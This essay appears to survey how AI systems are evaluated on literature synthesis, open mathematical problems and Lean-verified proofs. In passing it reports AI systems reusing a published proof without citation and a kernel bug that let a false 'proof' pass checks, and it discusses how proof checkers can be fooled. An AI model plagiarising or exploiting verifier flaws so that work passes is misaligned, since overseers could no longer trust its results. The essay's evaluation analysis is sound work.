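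In the third task, PaperQA2 looked for contradictions between papers, which mainly requires breadth because each claim must be compared with the rest of the literature. It checked claims from 93 biology papers and reported an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper. Experts who saw its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of these. Experts who judged a mixture of claims from the same passages, without seeing the reasoning, agreed with the system on about 60% of the claims and with one another on about 76%. Skarlinski and colleagues suspect that the system was overconfident.

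Nobody knows how many contradictions the system overlooked in the 93 papers, but a preliminary test suggests how often it misses them. The team turned half of the LitQA2 questions into false statements that a known paper contradicts, and the other half into true ones. The system judged 73% of all the statements correctly and wrongly flagged 7% of the true ones. Since there were equal numbers of each, it must have missed about 47% of the false statements.

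Later work from the same group suggests that combining findings is still harder than reporting them. Kosmos, a research agent from the FutureHouse spinout Edison Scientific, reads about 1,500 papers in one run. In *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), scientists checked statements from the agent's reports. They judged about 82% of the statements drawn from the literature to be accurate, but only about 58% of those that combined several findings into an interpretation.

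### A literature that experts know

High-temperature superconductivity suits a test of synthesis because physicists have argued about it since 1986 without agreeing on an explanation. Answering a question about it usually requires reconciling several kinds of measurement. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026), Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues assembled 12 leading specialists in cuprates, which are copper-based superconductors. The specialists wrote 67 questions and recommended 15 review articles, and the team used the references in those articles to collect 1,726 experimental papers.

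The team tested six systems in December 2024. GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced searched the open web. Google's NotebookLM and a custom-built system worked only from the collected papers. The specialists graded each answer's balance, completeness, brevity and evidence as good, acceptable or bad, without knowing which system had written it.

*Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026) reports that NotebookLM did best on balance, completeness and evidence, and that the custom system came second overall. Systems using the open web tended to mix established theories with highly speculative ones. The systems differed in their underlying models and instructions as well as their sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources. For example, the team had told NotebookLM to summarise the main points of view, which may explain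 part of its high score for balance. A cleaner experiment would run the same model with each set of sources.

All six systems did well on questions whose answer was a specific number, but worse on questions that required connecting papers. One question asked for evidence that cuprates have a quantum critical point, where the material changes from one phase to another at absolute zero. The specialists listed ten lines of evidence a full answer should include, and even the best answers covered only a few. The papers containing the missing evidence were in the collection, but they didn't use the phrase "quantum critical point", and the systems didn't identify them as relevant. On another question, systems cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in some cuprates but left out later papers in the collection that had overturned it.

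Guo and colleagues conclude that these systems fell well short of an expert. No specialist's answers went through the same blind grading, so the study doesn't measure the gap. A specialist writing from memory might also have left out several of the ten points. The systems are also now two years old, and the team notes that some of the specialists saw better text from newer models, though not better use of graphs.

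### Long research reports

Several AI companies now offer agents that spend minutes or hours searching and then write a report of many pages. Such a report has no single right answer, so evaluators often grade it with a rubric, a list of things that a good report should contain. An expert writes the criteria and gives each one a weight, and a grader, usually another model, decides which ones the report meets. The score is

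S = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and xᵢ is 1 if the report meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 2,500 criteria for *ResearchRubrics*. The leading agents of the time, from Google and OpenAI, met fewer than 68% of them, mostly because they missed unstated parts of the request or reasoned badly about what they had found. That figure alone doesn't show whether a specialist would have done better. A rubric also contains only what the expert who wrote it thought of, so an agent gets no credit for finding a crucial paper that the expert didn't know about. Similarly, a program scored against radiologists' labels gets no credit for finding a cancer they couldn't see.

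Asai, He and colleagues (2024) compared *OpenScholar*, a system that searches 45 million papers, directly with specialists. Scientists wrote answers to questions about the literature in their fields, and other scientists compared these with OpenScholar's answers. The graders preferred the version built on GPT-4o to the human answer 70% of the time, but preferred GPT-4o without the paper search only 32% of the time. Both used the same underlying model, so the difference comes from the search and the procedure around it. OpenScholar's answers were also longer, which helps when graders value coverage. The result is still better evidence of superhuman synthesis than the LitQA2 scores, because the specialists did the same task and the answers drew on several papers.

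Evaluators also measure a report's citation accuracy, the share of cited statements that the source supports, and its citation coverage, the share of all statements that have a supporting source. In the gene articles, WikiCrow's citation accuracy was 86% and its coverage 83%, compared with 71% and 62% for Wikipedia.

A very short report can score 100% on citation accuracy, so some evaluators also count the supported citations. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a model to extract each statement with its link, open the page and check whether the page supported the statement. Perplexity's agent had a citation accuracy of about 90% and 31 supported citations per report, compared with about 81% and 111 for Google's. A reader who plans to check everything might still prefer Google's agent, but one who wants a reliable summary might prefer Perplexity's.

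Neither measure shows whether the source itself is right. The early superconductivity papers reported a result that later work overturned, so an answer citing them would pass a citation check. To catch the mistake, the grader has to know about the later papers the answer didn't cite.

### What a synthesis leaves out

Omissions in a report are harder to detect than false statements, which a suspicious reader can look up. If 75 papers bear on a question and a report cites 30 of them correctly, every citation check will succeed, and a reader who knows only those 30 has no reason to suspect that the other 45 exist. Forecasters also have to combine many sources, but their forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens.

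The cuprate specialists could spot omissions because they knew the field. Reading 1,726 papers at one an hour takes about ten months, which is manageable over a career. Nobody has that knowledge of the much larger literature Cheng and colleagues studied. They took the most-cited tenth of the 179,538 superconductivity publications, nearly 18,000 papers, and had a language model score each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine proposed explanations of superconductivity. The combined scores reproduced patterns physicists already knew, such as the close connection between neutron-scattering experiments and one of the magnetic explanations.

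This agreement is reassuring, but it can't show that the model understands the field better than physicists do. Where the model's account differed from theirs, there would be no independent way to tell a discovery from a mistake. Cheng and colleagues also rescored 50 papers using reworded instructions, other settings and other models. The overall pattern of scores stayed similar, with the largest disagreements between different models. This is evidence that the scoring is consistent, but a model could still miss the same thing every time.

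Evaluators can measure omissions if they know in advance what there is to find. The PaperQA2 study did this with false statements, and BrowseComp-Plus does it with a known set of supporting documents, of which GPT-5 with the better search program retrieved 79%. But planted items may be easier to find than real ones. A false statement made from an exam question has one paper that plainly contradicts it, while real contradictions are often partial or depend on different experimental conditions.

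Another approach estimates the total from the overlap between two searches, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then catching a second batch. If one search finds n₁ relevant papers, another finds n₂, and m papers appear in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Suppose an AI system finds 60 relevant papers and a specialist finds 50, with 40 in common. Multiplying 60 by 50 and dividing by 40 gives an estimate of 75 relevant papers in total. Together they found 70, so about five are still missing. This formula assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to miss papers that describe the subject in unfamiliar words, as the cuprate systems did, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

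An evaluator can show that a system searches a literature more thoroughly than a specialist even if nobody has read all of it, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the total number of relevant papers. If the system found 60 and the specialist found 50, the system found more whether the total is 75 or 200. A third person has to judge the papers' relevance without knowing who found which. It is harder to show that the system reaches better conclusions, because some papers matter more than others. If the specialist found ten papers that the system missed, and one of them overturned the early results, the specialist may have the right answer with fewer sources.

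## Solving problems no human had solved

A system that solves an open problem can't have copied the answer, because nobody had one. This mostly removes the worry about contamination. If specialists worked on the problem for decades and failed, their failure also provides a human baseline without evaluators having to hire anyone. The baseline is rough, though, because nobody records how many people attempted a problem or for how long.

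The problem also has to be one that nobody has solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found solutions in existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main database of Erdős problems, didn't know about. Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

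### Tests built from open questions

For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They kept popular questions that were at least two years old and had received no answers. Models then removed questions that were vague or looked easy, and human reviewers chose the final 500, on subjects from mathematics to mythology.

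Because the questions have no answer key, the team uses models as validators to check each proposed answer for errors of fact and logic, often several times. People then examine the answers that pass. The best model got past the validators on 15% of the questions, and people have confirmed some of those answers. The true success rate could be higher or lower, because validators can reject right answers and pass wrong ones. The team had to measure the validators' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, which has many wrong answers in its key. It is also hard to know whether any expert ever tried to answer a given Stack Exchange question.

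FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems from Epoch AI, requires evidence that people have tried to solve each problem. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that even in the lowest of its four tiers, "moderately interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A program called a verifier checks each proposed solution, so the problems ask for concrete objects or algorithms. This excludes many important questions, and Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at the kind that remain. Epoch AI also guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm, so a model's failure on any one problem is hard to interpret.

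The first open FrontierMath problem that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that they had tried several times to prove it and failed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page, the organisers removed the problem in July 2026 because, in hindsight, they decided it wasn't notable enough. Problems often look easier once somebody has solved them, so a rating made beforehand is better evidence of difficulty than one made afterwards.

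### First Proof

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, uses problems that somebody has solved without publishing the solution. The problems are therefore not strictly open, but a model can't have copied the answers, and the authors can say how long their own solutions took.

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research as the first round of *First Proof* and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Anyone could take part, and the organisers didn't grade the entries, so the round produced no official score. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its entries were the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment".

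The organisers ran the second round themselves, giving four systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. Across the four systems, seven of the ten problems received at least one solution that was flawless or needed only minor corrections. The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

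The time a problem had taken its authors was a poor predictor of whether the systems could solve it. One system solved a problem about randomly disturbed equations that had taken its authors four to five weeks, using a new approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it. Three systems solved another problem by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related conjecture. Two of them reused the proof's labels without citing it, which the organisers say would count as plagiarism in a human submission.

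In the third round, held in October, wrong proofs could now lose points, while a blank or an admitted partial solution scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, a system built by academics, solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the other three systems solved four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Even a system that solved all ten would only have matched the problems' authors, who had already solved them, though it would probably have been much faster.

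### Three ways to check a solution

When nobody has a solution to compare with, confidence in a result depends on how people can check it. A counterexample, a factorisation and a long proof, all from 2026, show how much this varies.

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different inputs can never give the same output. It had been open since 1939, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026).

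On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) writes it as:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, at the second input, f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. A student can check the rest in a few minutes without knowing how Claude found the map.

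Evaluators can check a factorisation, such as the September factorisation of RSA-260 discussed earlier, just by multiplying the factors. This proves that the factors are right but doesn't measure the mathematical insight used to find them. A search for factors can also succeed because of better software or more computing power.

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for one fixed ε above zero. The proof needed human reviewers.

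Nobody could check this result by counting pairs. In the version published in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), ε is about 6 × 10^−38, so n^(1+ε) doesn't reach even 2n until n has about 5 × 10^36 digits. Specialists had to follow the proof, which uses advanced number theory. The nine mathematicians who wrote the paper confirmed the result, simplified the proof and generalised it somewhat.

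Specialists can take a long time to check a proof and can still get it wrong. In August Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure", a way of describing it consistently with complex numbers. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1947. Kakaes, in *Transformation*, quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling the paper of nearly 100 pages "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". An influential 1996 paper had claimed that no such structure could exist, and mathematicians now think that paper was mistaken. A computer-checked proof depends much less on human readers.

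### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. By 2026 mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

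Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. As a safeguard, according to Anthropic's record of the session, each copy had to test its argument on a case similar to the zeta function in which the hypothesis is known to fail. If the argument seemed to prove the hypothesis in that case as well, it had to contain a mistake.

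Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis failed, but it produced the new bound. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the proof, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude and another employee produced a computer-checked version. Sumner mostly contributed messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". In November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, found with Claude. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released it in a form that a computer can check, with a short explanatory note.

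Claude's main step was to combine recent work by several mathematicians with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Within weeks, Lamzouri (2026) gave a conceptually simpler argument in *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then derived the bound from Bombieri's work and a paper by Murty and Zaharescu, and asked whether somebody could have done this 26 years before Claude. If so, humans had failed to find the result partly because nobody had put the two papers together. Noticing such combinations is still valuable, and a model trained on most of the literature has a clear advantage in doing so.

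### Ten solutions out of how many attempts?

Disclosing the 650 failed ideas was unusual. In early August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade, and put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

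The number of problems attempted matters a great deal. The table compares ten accepted solutions from 20 problems with ten from 1,000, assuming one $2,000 attempt per problem.

| | 20 problems | 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 1% |
| 95% interval for the success rate | 30% to 70% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Cost per solution | $4,000 | $200,000 |
| Accepted proofs expected if every proof is wrong and reviewers miss 1% of wrong proofs | 0.2 | 10 |

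The system in the first case is worth trying on almost any similar problem, but a mathematician who brought a new problem to the system in the second case should expect it to fail. The last row is more worrying because, if reviewers miss one wrong proof in 100, we should expect them to accept ten wrong proofs from a system that made 1,000 attempts and solved nothing. This can't happen when a calculation settles the answer, so the Jacobian counterexample is right however many other maps Claude tried first.

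Some evaluators do report the number of problems attempted. *Bolzano* (2026) tested an automated research system on 420 open problems from papers accepted at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. The system produced 41 promising results. The researchers checked four solutions carefully and had the original papers' authors verify them, which gives a confirmed rate of about 1%. The true rate may be higher, since the researchers counted only those four.

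In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified when released. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another 14.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the most controlled of these tests. Bloom chose 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered significant and difficult. Five models got one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

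Astra solved one of the five problems in all six attempts and another in all four, so luck is an unlikely explanation for those two. Requiring a computer-checkable proof lowers the scores, because writing one can take far more work than the mathematics itself. The unit distance proof was 18 pages long, and the computer-checked version was 1.2 million lines.

No mathematician who had tried these 68 problems had solved them, and Astra solved 3%. This low rate suggests that Astra would probably fail on the next such problem. It doesn't show that specialists would do better, because nobody has given them the same problems and the same 72 hours.

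### How hard people had tried

Human effort on the unit distance problem is unusually well documented. Noga Alon, one of the nine mathematicians who reviewed the disproof, believes that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation".

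But Bloom thinks most of that effort went into proving the conjecture, because Erdős believed it was true. To find the counterexample, someone had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove it, think that generalising Erdős's original grid of points was promising, and know the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Bloom credits AI with "superhuman levels of patience" in pursuing approaches that people dismiss, combined with broad technical knowledge.

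Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. "Look for a counterexample" would be one hint for the unit distance problem, and Gowers guesses that the whole series is fairly short. On this view, AI has a particular advantage on problems whose solutions are surprising but need few new ideas, though it could still be behind people on problems that need many. Gowers wrote this in May and predicted that AI would soon solve problems that are harder to explain away.

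The Jacobian conjecture also had a long record of failed attempts. Van den Essen had worked on it since 1985, and he published a paper on it less than two months after Alpöge's announcement. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how to find a counterexample using only elementary mathematics. He already knew that a counterexample existed and what one looked like, so his method doesn't show that the problem had been easy. For decades, anyone searching for a counterexample had risked spending years on something that might not exist.

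### Dividing the credit

A correct solution does not show who found it. Van den Essen writes that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example, apart from the use of Claude. The counterexample is mathematically certain, but without a record of how it was found, it is weak evidence of what Claude can do alone.

Epoch AI has had to decide such cases for its open problems. One was to find a polynomial whose symmetries form the group M23. A team solved it with AI in August, but one member said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI reasoning, so Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. The next day it provisionally credited AI with a result found by three people and Claude, a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions.

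In September Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for cases where AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when an analysis allows only two categories. That is reasonable for tracking how AI is changing mathematics, but it would exaggerate what AI can do alone. The second round of First Proof is better evidence of autonomous ability, because the organisers ran the systems themselves and published the prompts, logs and costs. The unit distance result falls between the "human + AI" cases and First Proof as evidence of this ability. The model produced its proof in one shot, and people then used another AI tool to improve the writing, but OpenAI ran the model privately.

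### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are whole numbers or fractions, and a rule combines two of them to get another. The rank is, roughly, the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest. Curves of high rank are extremely hard to find. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29 in 2024, the first new record in 18 years.

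Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank* credits Claude, together with Alpöge and Ava Howell, for a curve of rank at least 30 on 20 August 2026 and one of rank at least 31 three days later. Bischoff, in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, contrasts those few days with the years mathematicians had spent searching. These results are easy to check because a program can confirm that each listed point lies on the curve and calculate whether the points are independent.

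The record lasted less than two months. By 17 October, Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported on Mastodon. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on the curve. Claude's team had beaten every previous human search but hadn't established a lasting advantage over the specialists.

The AI-assisted searches that raised the record from 29 to 32 relied on a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* headlined its November report "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". Epoch AI had included the problem hoping that an AI solution would come from "a useful new idea", but the searches mostly showed how much further an old idea could go. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks have an upper limit. Another record curve can't settle that question, because it would show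 only that any limit is at least as high as the new record.

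## Proofs checked by computer

A record elliptic curve is easy to check because the claim comes with a list of points that a program can test. Most theorems cover infinitely many cases and have no such list, so the only evidence is an argument that somebody has to follow from beginning to end. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians.

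Formal proofs also offer a way around Manheim's worry that human grading will fail once AI systems surpass the graders. If a program can check a proof, no person has to grade it, so the proof can be too long for anyone to read.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

A theorem in Lean consists of a statement and a proof. Here is a complete example:

`theorem square : ∃ n : Nat, n * n = 49 := ⟨7, rfl⟩`

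The statement comes after the name and is that some natural number n satisfies n × n = 49. The proof follows the `:=` sign. It consists of the number 7 and `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", which makes Lean compute both sides of the equation and check that they match. If someone changes the 7 to an 8, Lean gets 64 on one side and 49 on the other and rejects the proof.

Proving a statement about every natural number takes more than one calculation. The proof might use induction, which shows that the claim holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. Lean checks that the proof contains both parts and that each follows from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems.

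A small part of Lean, called the kernel, determines whether a proof is accepted. It computes what the proof establishes and compares that with the statement. Other parts of Lean fill in routine steps, but the kernel checks whatever they produce, so mistakes in those parts can't make a false theorem pass. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

People writing proofs in Lean rarely start from the axioms, because they can build on its shared library, Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. Translating a written proof into a formal one used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced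 that AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines, with no comments. At ten seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read them. Alpöge had also drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

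*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta report that Alpöge, a number theorist, guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore evidence of what a number theorist and Claude can do together, not of what Claude can do alone.

Within about a day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). That speed is unusual. Also on 20 November, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another attempted proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. A specialist had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

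The communities organised their checks around four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematics? Does the code compile? Does the code actually prove that statement? Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel? Buzzard wanted readers to ask all four about any AI-written Lean proof.

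### Does the formal statement match?

A kernel can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so a person has to read it. For the Riemann hypothesis this is fairly easy, because Mathlib already had a short definition that experts had examined. In ordinary notation it is:

For every complex number s other than 1 and the negative even numbers, if ζ(s) = 0, then the real part of s is 1/2.

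Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains what each condition excludes. The zeta function, ζ, is zero at every negative even number, so the statement would be false without the first condition. The condition s ≠ 1 is only a precaution. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977.

That construction comes from *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025). Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis lacked the condition s ≠ 1, as Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out. If the arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

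Alpöge's release also proves the corresponding statements for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Mathlib does not include these statements, so readers had to check them separately. A person has to read about twenty lines in total to know what the 17 million lines prove.

People often notice that a formal statement is false because they can't prove it. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Statements that are accidentally too weak are more dangerous because they can still be proved. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum about inconsistent assumptions placed before a theorem. If a theorem assumes that a number is both even and odd, any conclusion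 follows.

Some statements take much more reading to check. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

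### What OpenAI's Lean files prove

OpenAI's October release shows how little the presence of Lean code can mean. Published counts of its contents are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 722 | Papers |
| 372 | Groups of related results (Quanta counted 377 results) |
| 42% | Share with a complete Lean proof on 10 October |
| About 45% | Share of papers with some Lean code, as given on 12 November |
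| 290 | Theorems with some Lean code |
| About 38 | Theorems among those 290 whose code doesn't state the paper's main result |

The 42% comes from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and the last three figures come from Buzzard. The two percentages differ at least partly because Leech and colleagues counted only complete proofs, while Buzzard included any Lean code. The dates of the counts may also matter, since OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add formal proofs as it obtained them. 45% of 722 is about 325 papers, more than the 290 theorems, probably because some theorems involve more than one paper.

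Without the 38, about 252 theorems remain whose Lean code at least states the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that the other files did. One of those papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. Its Lean code proves the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers the corollary impressive.

Other results in the release are much easier to trust. One paper proves in 199 pages that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of zeta, so there is little room for a misleading definition.

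The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Buzzard had no reason to expect that the Lean proofs would fail his tests, but by mid-November nobody had run the tests on many of them.

### Does the code compile?

When someone compiles a Lean project, Lean reads every file, fills in the routine steps and passes the results to the kernel. For very large proofs, the main obstacle is computing power. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code in a sandbox because compiling a Lean project can run other code, which could in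 theory delete his files.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof without errors on the day of its release (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). By the next day, dozens of other people had done the same.

A proof can compile and still be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue check marks that normally mean Lean has accepted it. The bug was in the code Lean uses to cut up text, not in the kernel's logic. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used for the Riemann proof. This is a good reason to export a finished proof and check it with programs other than the one that compiled it.

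### Does the code prove that statement?

A Lean project can display the right statement but prove something else. The author might have redefined a symbol elsewhere in the code, added a convenient axiom, or left a gap marked with the placeholder `sorry`. Rute estimates that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

A program called Comparator looks for such substitutions. Someone first writes the intended statement in a separate "challenge" file. Comparator then checks whether the submitted theorem matches that statement exactly, which axioms it uses, and whether a kernel accepts its proof. Reservoir, Lean's package index, lists the conditions under which the result is reliable. One is that nobody has already compiled the submitted code on the same machine, because the code could have altered the challenge file during compilation.

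The challenge file for the Riemann proof imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independently written tool both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official copies, which rules out a tampered definition of zeta.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

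The remaining danger is a bug in the kernel. In July 2026 such a bug let through an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

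Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written by Chris Bailey. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains what went wrong.

The bug involved nested inductive types. An inductive type defines a kind of object by listing the ways to build it, and a nested one has another structure inside it, such as a tree in which each branch point holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates such a definition into a simpler auxiliary one. The translation dropped any part of the original definition that played no role in building the objects, so the kernel never checked that part. An author could put an invalid expression there and use it to prove `False`, Lean's name for a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the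 same method could have "proved" the Collatz conjecture.

Nanoda checked the part the kernel had missed, but Kumar used a week-old version with an unrelated bug that let the same expression through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Kiran Gopinathan reported a short version of the problem on 28 July, and the Lean team had a fix ready an hour later.

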